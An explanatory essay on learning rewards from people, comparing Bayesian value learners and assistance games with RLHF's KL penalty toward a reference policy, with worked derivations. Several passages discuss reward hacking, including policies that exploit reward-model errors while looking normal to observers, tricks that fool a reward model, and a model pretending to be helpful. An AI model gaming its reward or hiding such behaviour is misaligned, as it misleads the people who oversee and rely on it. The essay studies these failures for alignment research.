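# Optimizing near a reference policy instead of maximizing a learned reward

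## Two ways to act on a reward learned from people

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The machine's policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. In chess or Go, the reward can be winning. But nobody can write down a reward function for most of what people want from a machine, such as a good summary, so the machine has to learn it from people's behaviour or from their judgments of its work.

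One design for acting on a learned reward, the formal value learner, comes from theory. It keeps a probability for every reward function that people might have, updates those probabilities as it watches people, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The other design comes from the training of language models. Engineers fit a single reward function to human judgments, then train the model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier model. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) describe the second design as the dominant way to make general AI assistants and argue that the first would do better.

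### A probability for every reward function

The theory started with the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that a person already acts optimally and asked which reward function that person is maximizing. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell used heuristics to choose one, favouring the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives.

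Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the whole set and put probabilities on it. Their agent begins with a prior, the probabilities it gives to candidate reward functions before it has seen anything. To learn from a person's choices it also needs a rationality model, an assumption about how those choices depend on what the person wants. They chose an exponential rule, usually called Boltzmann choice:

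P(choice) ∝ exp(λ × reward)

The probability of each option is the exponential of λ times its reward, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all options. When a choice has later consequences, Ramachandran and Amir use its long-run value instead of the immediate reward. The rationality coefficient λ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ by one unit of reward, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at λ = 0, 73% at λ = 1 and 95% at λ = 3. The posterior probability of each reward function is its prior probability times the probability of the observed choice under that function, rescaled so that the posterior sums to one.

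Suppose an assistant is helping someone with a folder of old drafts and has two candidate reward functions. Under the first, the drafts are clutter, and deleting one is worth 1. Under the second, they are a record that the person values, and deleting one is worth −2. Keeping a draft is worth 0 either way. The assistant starts at even odds, with λ = 1, and sees the person delete a draft. Under Boltzmann choice, the probability of that act is 73% if the drafts are clutter and 12% if they are a record, so the posterior probability of "clutter" rises from 50% to 86%. At λ = 3 it would rise above 99%. At λ = 0 it would stay at 50%, because the deletion would carry no information.

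In this setup the person is only something to observe. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a second player. Human and robot share the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The robot therefore has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, even when that means giving up some immediate reward. For example, a person who makes coffee as fast as possible teaches the robot little about making coffee, and does better to show it where the spare beans are. The paper proves that the best joint strategy needs only the robot's current posterior over the reward and the present state of the world, not the rest of the robot's history.

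Games of this kind are now called assistance games. By Laidlaw and colleagues' count, most earlier work used games with around ten or fewer possible rewards. Their own game has more than 10^400. In it, an assistant helps a person build a house in a Minecraft-like world without having seen the plan. With a simulated human, their trained assistant cut the human's building actions from about 200 to 158, and it also reduced the work of real players. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game in which the human's preferences may change from round to round. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what a robot learns from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done if they had wanted something else. Inferring a posterior over rewards from behaviour therefore requires some model of the human's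 rationality.

### Uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious

It is tempting to think that an agent which knows it may be wrong about the reward will tread carefully. In general it won't.

In the folder example, the assistant assigns 86% probability to "clutter" and 14% to "record", and must decide whether to delete the remaining drafts without any further evidence. Deleting a draft has an expected reward of 0.86 × 1 + 0.14 × (−2) = 0.58, while keeping it has an expected reward of 0. So the assistant deletes them all, with a 14% chance that it is destroying something the person values. A second assistant that was certain that deleting a draft is worth exactly 0.58 would also delete them all.

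The general argument takes one line. The expected reward of a policy π is a sum over actions a of the probability of the action times its reward R(a). Averaging that sum over the posterior gives

E[ Σ π(a) R(a) ] = Σ π(a) E[R(a)]

because the policy's probabilities do not depend on which reward function is the true one. The right-hand side is the score of π under a single reward function, the posterior mean. Whichever policy is best for the mean is therefore best under the uncertainty. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for long sequences of actions too, where it holds because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards.

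Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the result to a robot that first watches a human and then works alone. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two staples, so the robot concludes that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. It acts as though θ were 1/6, the midpoint of the range, and the width of the range doesn't affect its decision. It therefore makes 90 staples, which score 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch and 15 for 90 paperclips.

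An assistant that maximizes expected reward can ignore its uncertainty and act on the mean reward when its posterior is fixed and it can't learn more. The uncertainty matters if the assistant can ask about the drafts before touching them. It will then delete them only if the answer is "clutter", which raises its expected reward from 0.58 to 0.86, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.28 in reward for the answer. An assistant certain that deleting the drafts is worth 0.58 would give up nothing. A designer could also make the assistant cautious by replacing expected reward with a criterion that gives bad cases extra weight, but then the caution comes from the new criterion.

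This partly answers the complaint that language models train on one reward function where theory calls for a distribution. If that function were the posterior mean, and the model could not learn more before acting, training on it would work as well as using the full distribution. But a fitted reward may not be close to the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir warn that when a posterior has several separate peaks, as it typically does in these problems, the most probable reward function represents it less well than the mean.

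### One reward model and a penalty

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains something close to the practical design as a special case. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an efficient way to play the game might be for the human to first communicate the reward function to the robot, after which both can run ordinary reinforcement learning. Training from human feedback works roughly this way, with human comparisons communicating the reward noisily and only in part.

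The starting point is a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives one the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia, the kind of text that follows such words on web pages. Such a model is already a policy in the technical sense, and the only part of the decision problem still missing is the reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the situation, the next token (a word or part of one) as the action, and appending that token as the action's only effect.

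Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) presented an early and influential version of the method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They showed people four continuations of a text and asked which was best. They used the answers to train a reward model, a network that gives each response one score, to score the chosen continuations above the rest. They then trained the policy by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring text. 5,000 comparisons were enough to train the policy to write cheerful or vividly descriptive continuations, which people preferred to the original model's text 86% of the time.

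The policy did not train on the raw score, however. It maximized

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

where π is the policy in training and π0 is the reference policy, a fixed model from which π pays a penalty for departing. The reference may be a base model or a fine-tuned version of one. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is often the model that has already learned from worked examples of good answers.

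KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π0(y) )

The divergence is the average, over the responses y that the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose only two replies are possible, a polite one and a curt one, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If training raises the probability of the polite reply to 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The divergence is larger when the new behaviour was rare under the reference policy. If the polite reply had started at 0.01, raising it to 0.9 would give a divergence of about 3.8 nats, ten times as much.

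The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. If the polite reply earns a reward of 1 and the curt one 0, the first move gains 0.4 in expected reward and the second gains 0.89. At β = 0.1, both gains exceed their penalties. At β = 1, the first gain is barely larger than its penalty, and the second is far smaller. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference. The policy that makes the best trade-off has an exact formula, which reweights the reference policy's probability for each response by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 nats in one set of runs with a small model. At that distance, a typical response from the trained policy is roughly 3,000 times more probable under that policy than under the reference.

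Researchers have given three reasons to penalize a policy for moving away from the reference policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that a policy that maximizes reward alone puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This happens even when the reward is perfect, and it is undesirable because a language model should give varied responses. Ziegler and colleagues also wanted to preserve variety, and gave two further reasons. Their labelers judged only style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reward model had also been trained on samples of the original model's text, so its scores became less reliable as the policy moved away from that text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this last reason in its current form, which is that a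 policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

The recipe has gained stages since 2019. According to Lambert, training from human feedback is now one of several, and much of the newer reinforcement learning uses answers that a program can check. The penalty is no longer universal. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent work that omits it.

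### Three jobs

The formal design gives its extra parts three jobs: caution where evidence is thin, asking and deferring, and allowance for human error.

Because uncertainty does not make the assistant cautious, caution has to come mostly from its prior. Before the assistant saw anyone delete a draft, its odds were even and the mean value of a deletion was −0.5, so it would have left the folder alone. When evidence is thin, the prior largely determines what the assistant does, whether that prior is sensible or rash. A reward model has no such explicit prior to fall back on. It returns one number for any response, including responses unlike any that people have judged.

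A formal value learner has reason to ask people questions, defer to them, and let them stop it, because they have information that it lacks. Theorists study the last case as the off-switch game. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that ordinary training from human feedback discourages such behavior, because a model that learns to produce highly rated single responses has little reason to ask what the user meant or to hedge.

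The rationality model accounts for human error, in particular through λ. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best with an intermediate λ. If λ was too low, the robot learned nothing from what it watched, and if λ was too high, many different rewards predicted the same path, so the human could not signal which one was right. Errors and disagreements are also common in the language-model data. When Ziegler and colleagues labeled four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and they agreed with their hired labelers on only 38% of the sentiment comparisons. The reward model assumes that people choose noisily, since the usual fitting method, the Bradley-Terry model, has the same exponential form as Boltzmann choice, but it still reduces their choices to one score.

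The reference policy is a probability distribution over text, with no candidate reward functions and no λ. Yet it appears in the objective roughly where a prior would, and Ziegler and colleagues put it there partly to keep the policy within the range where the learned reward could be trusted, which sounds much like caution where evidence is thin. It is much less obvious how a penalty for unusual text could get a model to ask a question, give way to a person or discount a labeler's mistake. Does the reference policy do any of the three jobs, and if so, how well?

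## How the penalty toward a reference policy works

Whether the reference policy can do any of these jobs depends on the policy that training with the penalty produces, which can be derived exactly for a fixed learned reward.

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question. The reference policy gives A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%, and the reward model gives them scores of 1, 2 and 5. A policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives C. C may be an excellent answer that the reference policy rarely gives, or nonsense that the reward model scores too highly. The calculation below is the same in either case.

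### The best policy under the penalty

Write r(y) for the learned reward of a response y. The penalized objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π0(y) )

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), dividing the objective by β brings everything under one logarithm:

J(π) / β = Σ π(y) ln( π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) )

The product π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it sums to some number Z instead of to one. Dividing by Z corrects that and defines a new policy:

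π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Putting Z π*(y) in place of the product gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and its score is β ln Z.

For the three answers at β = 1, the products are 0.60 × e = 1.63, 0.39 × e² = 2.88 and 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48. They sum to about 6.00, so the best policy gives A 27% of the time, B 48% and C 25%. Its penalized score is ln 6.00, or 1.79, compared with 1.43 for the reference policy. Always giving C earns a reward of 5, but subtracting the penalty of ln 100 leaves 0.39, so maximizing reward alone scores worse under this objective than keeping the reference policy.

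| Policy | A | B | C | Expected learned reward | Divergence from π0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 39% | 1% | 1.43 | 0 |
| β = 5 | 54.6% | 43.4% | 2.0% | 1.51 | 0.009 |
| β = 1 | 27.2% | 48.1% | 24.7% | 2.47 | 0.68 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.8% | 8.7% | 89.5% | 4.67 | 3.83 |
| Pure maximizer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.00 | 4.61 |

Under the formula, the odds between two responses are their odds under the reference policy, multiplied by the exponential of their difference in reward divided by β. C's reward is four points higher than A's, so at β = 1 its odds against A rise by a factor of e⁴, about 55, from 1:60 to roughly 0.9:1. To be as likely as A, C would need a lead of β × ln 60, or about 4.1β, which is more than 20 points at β = 5. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the odds. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means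 little without the scale of the rewards.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model. A response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^470 forms. Training gets by without it because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, one can fold the penalty into the reward. Each sampled response then earns

r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π0(y) )

which is its learned reward, minus a charge if the policy has made the response more common than it was, or plus a bonus if the policy has made it rarer. At π* these net rewards are all equal. In the example at β = 1, A earns 1 + 0.79, B earns 2 − 0.21 and C earns 5 − 3.21, which is 1.79 in each case. If C were more common than 25%, it would earn less than the average of the other answers, and training would push it back down.

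A large β keeps the policy near its starting point only if the reference policy stays fixed across rounds of training. If a second round uses the first round's π* as its reference, its exponential factor multiplies the first round's. Five rounds at β = 5 on the same reward, each starting from the previous round's result and using it as the reference, therefore produce the same policy as one round at β = 1, with C at 25%.

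### The first reasons for the penalty

The method is older than its use with human feedback. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, traces it to 2017 work by Jaques and colleagues, who called it conservative fine-tuning. They trained one model to write melodies, rewarding it for following music theory, and another to propose organic molecules, rewarding it for molecules that are easy to synthesize. A model fine-tuned only to maximize its reward often drifts far from the original model and loses abilities it had, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Jaques and colleagues added the penalty to limit this drift.

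Their rewards were explicit criteria, which can be accurate but incomplete. The rules of music theory, for example, leave out much of what makes a melody worth hearing, and a model of existing melodies can supply some of what is missing. The style reward that Ziegler and colleagues learned from comparisons was incomplete too, but it could also be wrong, so the same penalty had to deal with both problems.

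A reward can do a lot of damage just by being incomplete. Khalifa and colleagues (2021) gave a language model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Many ordinary sentences would have earned the full reward, but without a penalty the model ended up repeating "Paris" over and over. The objective didn't favour an ordinary sentence about Paris over a string of repetitions, since both earned 1. Under the penalty, every text that contains the word receives the same multiplier, so these texts keep the proportions they had under the reference policy, and natural sentences stay far more common than strings of repetitions.

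Korbak reports that the reward and the divergence are often hard to balance when training with a KL penalty, and that training often becomes unstable. A training run may therefore not reach the exact optimum.

### Bayesian updating of a distribution over text

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, the exponential of the reward as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. Their derivation introduces a yes-or-no event, which we can picture as a judge approving a response. Subtracting 5 from every reward in the example leaves π* unchanged and makes the highest reward zero. The judge then approves each response with probability exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the shifted reward. At β = 1, the judge approves 1.8% of A answers, 5% of B answers and every C. If we draw answers from the reference policy and discard those the judge rejects, the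 remaining answers follow π* exactly. About 4% of the answers remain, and a quarter of these are C.

Discarding rejected drafts is a real method, called rejection sampling. It reaches the same target distribution as training but requires more computation when the model is used, with about 25 drafts per accepted answer in this example. Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian interpretation partly because it separates choosing a target distribution from choosing a method for reaching it. A model can go wrong because its designers chose the wrong target or because training missed the right one, and these problems need different remedies.

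Suppose r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the judge's approval probability is then the probability that the text is inoffensive, and π* is what the reference policy would write given that the text is inoffensive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) recommends building rewards this way, by asking people how likely it is that an output has some property and using the logarithm of their answer. It also notes that β controls the size of the update. At β = 0.5 the evidence counts twice, as if two independent judges had to approve. As β falls toward zero, the reward comes to count as conclusive evidence, and π* concentrates on the top-scoring responses.

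The hypotheses in this update are pieces of text, whereas a formal value learner's hypotheses are reward functions. The assistant in the folder example learned something about a person by seeing them delete a draft. A policy moving from π0 to π* observes no human choice, because the human comparisons have already been used to train the reward model, and the formula takes that model's scores as given. The 25% for C is how often the policy will write C, not a credence that C is the best answer, since the learned reward scores C highest.

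So the posterior over text doesn't depend on how well the evidence supports the reward. At β = 1, π* would give C 25% of the time whether the score of 5 rested on ten thousand comparisons, on two, or on a guess about a kind of text that no labeler had ever seen. Korbak lists the representation of diverse human preferences as an open problem, and suggests that a more principled approach would average over several moral outlooks when scoring a model's output. That would add uncertainty about the reward, which the Bayesian reading of the penalty leaves out. A separate mathematical result, in which an imagined adversary can alter the reward, does connect the penalty to uncertainty about rewards.

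Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that maximizing reward without a divergence term makes the model's text degenerate, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. This supports the claim that the target distribution accounts for much of the penalized method's success. It doesn't show that the target is correct, because the designer stipulates both the event of a judge's approval and its probabilities, and Bayes' rule can't test whether those probabilities reflect what people want.

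The reading also leaves practical questions open, as its proponents acknowledge. It gives little help in choosing β, and they had not explained why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training, a pattern Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. The formula for π* partly explains this pattern. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then π* raises the expected reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain equals σ times the square root of twice the divergence. But this relation describes the optimal policies for different values of β, and a policy partway through training need not match any of them.

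### A limit on how common any output can become

Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) under the reference policy, so it can't be smaller than the value of that exponential for the lowest reward. It follows that

π*(y) / π0(y) ≤ exp( (highest reward − lowest reward) / β )

No response can become more than this many times as common as it was under the reference policy. Rewards in the example span 4 points, so the limit is 2.2 at β = 5, about 55 at β = 1 and about 3,000 at β = 0.5. C becomes 2, 25 and 90 times as common at these values of β.

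The limit covers harms that the reward model does not detect. Suppose some responses have a cost, never negative, that is missing from the learned reward. The policy can multiply each response's probability by at most this factor, so it can multiply the expected cost by at most the same factor. The designer doesn't need to know which responses are costly, only that the reference policy rarely gives them. This is the closest the penalty comes to a guarantee, and it weakens very quickly as β falls. At β = 0.1 the factor is e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷, which is too large to protect against anything that matters in practice. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that designers should bound the reward, because this limits the size of the update.

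In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a more direct way to get such a limit. Her quantilizer ranks outputs by reward, keeps the top-ranked outputs that make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. Each output is then at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so any expected harm also grows by at most a factor of 1/q.

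With q = 0.04, the top fraction in the example contains all of C's 1% and 3 percentage points of B's 39%. The quantilizer therefore gives C 25% of the time, as the penalized policy does at β = 1, but it gives B the other 75% and never gives A. Its expected learned reward is 2.75 and its divergence from the base distribution is 1.3 nats. A penalized policy with the same divergence would have an expected learned reward of about 3.0, since π* by construction has the highest expected reward possible for its divergence. It would also give C about 40% of the time, which is more than 40 times as often as the base distribution does, compared with 25 times for the quantilizer.

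An inflated score affects the two designs very differently. If the reward model scores C at 10 instead of 5, the ranking is the same, so the quantilizer does not change, but the penalized policy at β = 1 goes from giving C 25% of the time to 98%. A quantilizer's limit depends only on q, while the penalty's limit depends on the largest score the reward model might produce, and reward models are least reliable on unusual responses. The quantilizer is safer if the main concern is a few wildly wrong scores, but the penalized policy makes better use of the size of the rewards when that size is meaningful.

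Hubinger and colleagues mention that a language model trained as a decision transformer could act something like a quantilizer. Such a model learns to predict the reward for an output before producing that output, so its user can ask for a moderately high reward instead of the highest possible one. They warn that a careless user could also ask for a reward far above any in the training data, where the model's behaviour is hard to predict.

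When rewards have no upper bound, keeping the divergence small no longer limits how much the expected reward can rise. Divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a few responses become far more common. For example, suppose a response has a probability of 10^−20 under the reference policy. A policy that gives this response once in a thousand times and otherwise copies the reference has a divergence of only about 0.04 nats. If the reward model scores the response at a million, the policy's expected reward rises by about a thousand. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* proves more generally that when learned rewards have a heavy enough tail, meaning that extreme scores are not rare enough, some policies achieve very high learned reward at low divergence while being no more useful than the reference policy. Such a policy matches the reference policy almost all the time, so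 someone watching its outputs could easily miss the problem.

These limits all apply to π* itself, but training produces a neural network that only approximates π*. At the exact optimum, responses with equal reward would keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. Hubinger and colleagues point out that fine-tuned models instead often settle on one high-reward way of responding and neglect others that would score equally well.

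### Stopgap or principle?

Korbak also published the Bayesian argument on an online forum, where someone objected that designers should work out more accurately what they care about and then optimize that. The objector argued that the best action is not a random one, so a policy should usually converge on the output that looks best. Staying close to the original distribution, they wrote, "feels like more of a hack".

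The objector also rejected the argument that the penalty is needed for variety. Someone who wants ten different solutions to a problem can reward the tenth for being a good attempt given that the first nine failed, which the objector thought made more sense than producing ten drafts that imitate web text. On this view, the penalty is a stopgap that keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing faster than people can update the reward model.

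The objector seems to be right here. Korbak and colleagues claim that variety matters even under a perfect reward, which is plausible for fiction or conversation but much less so for a shortest path through a maze. In a footnote, they concede that there is a case for wanting only the best translation or summary, but reply that a full distribution is still useful because it lets people measure the model's uncertainty and combine several samples into a better answer. Those are good reasons to want a distribution, but not reasons that it should resemble the one the model started with.

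The better argument for staying close to the reference policy is that the reward will never be perfect. Another commenter doubted that people will ever give reliable feedback on whether a model is telling the truth, and thought that staying close to existing data would protect against optimizing bad feedback. Korbak, in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a page that collects his forum comments, suggested that web text may already roughly match human preferences and need only an adjustment. The reward model would then have to be right only about text that resembles web text, which is far easier than being right about all possible text. He added that a Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly. In his thesis, he wrote that we will never be certain of having the right reward function, and that staying near human text could keep an agent's behaviour understandable to people and stop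 it from doing things no human would think of.

A further reason for the penalty applies only if the model is meant to be a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues think the safest use of a powerful language model may be to have it predict what careful people would write under specified conditions. The penalty would then be part of the design, because it helps keep the fine-tuned model a conditioned version of the original predictor. They are not sure that training achieves this. Even if it does, a reward for helpfulness might produce a prediction of a helpful AI or of an AI pretending to be helpful, and both would score well. Korbak thought much of the disagreement came down to whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of text, and accepted that closeness to the original distribution may have only instrumental value for a decision-maker.

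So both sides could accept a penalty today and still disagree about whether it should ever go away, because the stopgap view assumes that feedback will become good enough and the principled view assumes that it won't. The formula suggests a difficulty for both views. It penalizes C because the reference policy rarely writes it, but a response can be rare because it is bad, strange, or hard to produce. Suppose the reference policy produces a correct proof once in a hundred attempts, and a trick that fools the reward model equally often. At β = 1 and with a score of 5, each ends up at 25%, which is too rare for the proof and far too common for the trick. People who train models on problems with checkable answers care especially about responses like the proof, and Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to help the models learn.

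## Whether the penalty is reward uncertainty in another form

π* produces the proof and the trick equally often because its formula uses their scores without accounting for how uncertain those scores are. Deliberate caution about a learned reward requires a posterior over the reward that is wide where there is little evidence, and a decision rule that takes the width into account. A method from 2017 has both, so it is a good standard for judging the penalty.

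### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target. She expects only dirt and grass on the way, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and penalizes grass. If the robot then encounters lava, her reward gives it no penalty, or an arbitrary one, and a robot that maximizes this reward may drive straight into the lava.

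Under their method, the robot treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. The rationality model is Boltzmann choice again, except that the options are now reward functions:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp( λ × true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training )

Alice is more likely to write a given reward if it makes the robot behave well, by her real standards, in the places she had in mind. The coefficient λ measures how good she is at choosing such rewards. Her training maps contain no lava, so the true reward for crossing lava doesn't affect behaviour on them, and every possible value fits what she wrote equally well. The robot therefore learns something about grass from what she wrote, but its posterior over the reward for crossing lava is the same as its prior.

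Suppose that lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 to Alice, and that driving across it saves 2 points of travel. Its average worth is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward drives across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning this way would waste the uncertainty they had computed. Their robot draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and picks the route that does best under the worst of them. Crossing the lava could leave it 8 points worse off than going around, so it goes around. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines several stated rewards, each written for a different environment, instead plans with the posterior mean and mentions risk-averse planning as an alternative.

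The researchers tested this on simulated maps and measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot entered lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally. It also did better when two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training but different readings in testing, where one classified lava as a target and the other classified it as grass. Alice's reward could have been based on either sensor, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors classified as one.

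In the hardest versions, nothing in the robot's input marked lava as a separate terrain. Each cell produced 50 noisy numbers, and the stated reward was based only on examples of dirt, grass and targets. The cautious robot still avoided lava well when the reward was a linear function of the raw numbers. Both robots did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. The worlds were small, and no human designer took part. The researchers chose the stated rewards themselves, in some versions at random.

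Worst-case planning also fails to distinguish unknown dangers from unknown benefits. The robot avoids lava because it has no evidence about it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. They expected that it would be better to use the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions.

A detail in their appendix brings the method surprisingly close to the penalty. The robot has to compare each plan with a baseline, because a worst-case rule needs a zero point. Without a baseline, if the designer happens to describe one of two actions by a row of zeros, that action is worth 0 under every reward function, and the robot picks it unless the other action is better under all of them. The researchers tried three baselines: the robot's starting position, an average over all possible routes, and the typical behaviour that the stated reward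 had produced in training. The last worked best, which they thought was probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also includes comparison with baseline features among the ways to compute a cautious policy.

That baseline acts partly like a reference policy, because the robot falls back on familiar behaviour when the candidate rewards disagree. When they all agree that something new is better, though, the robot does it without penalty. A KL penalty applies to every departure from the reference policy, including those that any plausible reward function would favour.

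### The adversary inside the ordinary penalty

The penalty still has an exact worst-case interpretation. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that maximizing reward under a KL penalty is the same problem as maximizing reward against an imaginary opponent who can tamper with the reward. The paper extends earlier results, including one by Ortega and Lee (2014) for single decisions.

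The game goes as follows. The agent picks a policy π. The adversary then subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response, where a negative Δ(y) is an increase. The adversary has a budget:

Σ π0(y) exp( Δ(y)/β ) ≤ 1

The result is that

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π0) = the lowest expected value of r(y) − Δ(y) that the budget allows

The proof is short. Treat Δ itself as a reward for a moment. The derivation of π* showed that no policy can score more than β ln Σ π0(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) on the penalized objective for that reward, and the budget keeps this quantity at or below zero. The average of Δ under π, minus β × KL(π ‖ π0), is therefore at most zero, so the adversary can never take away more than the KL penalty. It can take away exactly that much by choosing

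Δ(y) = β ln( π(y) / π0(y) )

which uses up the whole budget, because the sum becomes Σ π(y) = 1.

In the example with three answers at β = 1, the worst allowed tampering raises A's reward by 0.79, lowers B's by 0.21 and lowers C's by 3.21. These are the same changes as folding the penalty into the reward, so every answer again has a reward of 1.79. Game theorists expect this equality, because the agent would shift towards any answer with a higher reward, and the adversary would then lower that answer's reward further.

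C loses the most because it is about 25 times as common as it was under π0. Brekelmans and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water, because it lowers the reward for whatever the policy does more often than the reference policy does. These changes are not the most likely mistakes in that reward function.

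### What the adversary is not allowed to do

For any reward function within the adversary's budget, the trained policy's expected reward is at least the value of the penalized objective, which is 1.79 in the example. The guarantee therefore covers some errors in the learned reward, and its usefulness depends on which ones.

Suppose the scores for A and B are right, but C is nonsense and worth 0 instead of 5. To represent this error, the adversary would have to subtract 5 from C's score and leave the others unchanged. The budget sum would then be 0.60 + 0.39 + 0.01 × e⁵, or 2.47, well over the limit of 1. The sum is already exactly 1 when no scores change, so even a tiny cut to C must be offset by raising another score. The set therefore excludes, at every value of β, the case where a reward model overrates one kind of response and scores everything else correctly, which is the error that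 most worries people who optimize against reward models.

We can extend the guarantee to this case. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any decision, so we can let the adversary offset its cut by raising all three rewards by ln 2.47, or 0.91, and then subtract 0.91 from the guarantee. This gives a lower bound of 0.89. If C is worth nothing, the policy earns 1.23, which is above the bound but below the 1.38 that the reference policy would earn without any training on the reward.

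A larger β lets the adversary change the rewards more. However much it raises the rewards of the other answers, it can lower C's by at most β ln 100, which is 23 points at β = 5 and 2.3 at β = 0.5. The guaranteed reward falls as β grows, from 2.75 at β = 0.5 to 1.47 at β = 5, so the designer has to accept a lower guarantee to cover more possible reward functions.

Another reason not to rely too heavily on the adversary is that its guarantee can change even when the best policy does not. Many reinforcement-learning methods give a policy a bonus for its entropy, or randomness, instead of a penalty for diverging from a reference policy. If the reference policy is uniform, the two objectives differ only by a constant and have the same best policy. But Brekelmans and colleagues show that the adversary for the entropy bonus can only raise rewards, so the same policy counts as robust to decreases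 under the penalty and only to increases under the bonus. They reasonably prefer the version with a reference policy, because robustness to increases is of little use. Still, since adding a constant to the objective changes the guarantee, the guarantee describes the objective at least as much as the policy.

### Rare is not the same as unknown

The allowed set depends only on π0 and β, so it is the same whether or not the reward model was trained on any response like C. But the uncertainty of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot depends on the environment for which Alice wrote the reward, so the robot would be less cautious about lava if she had tested on it.

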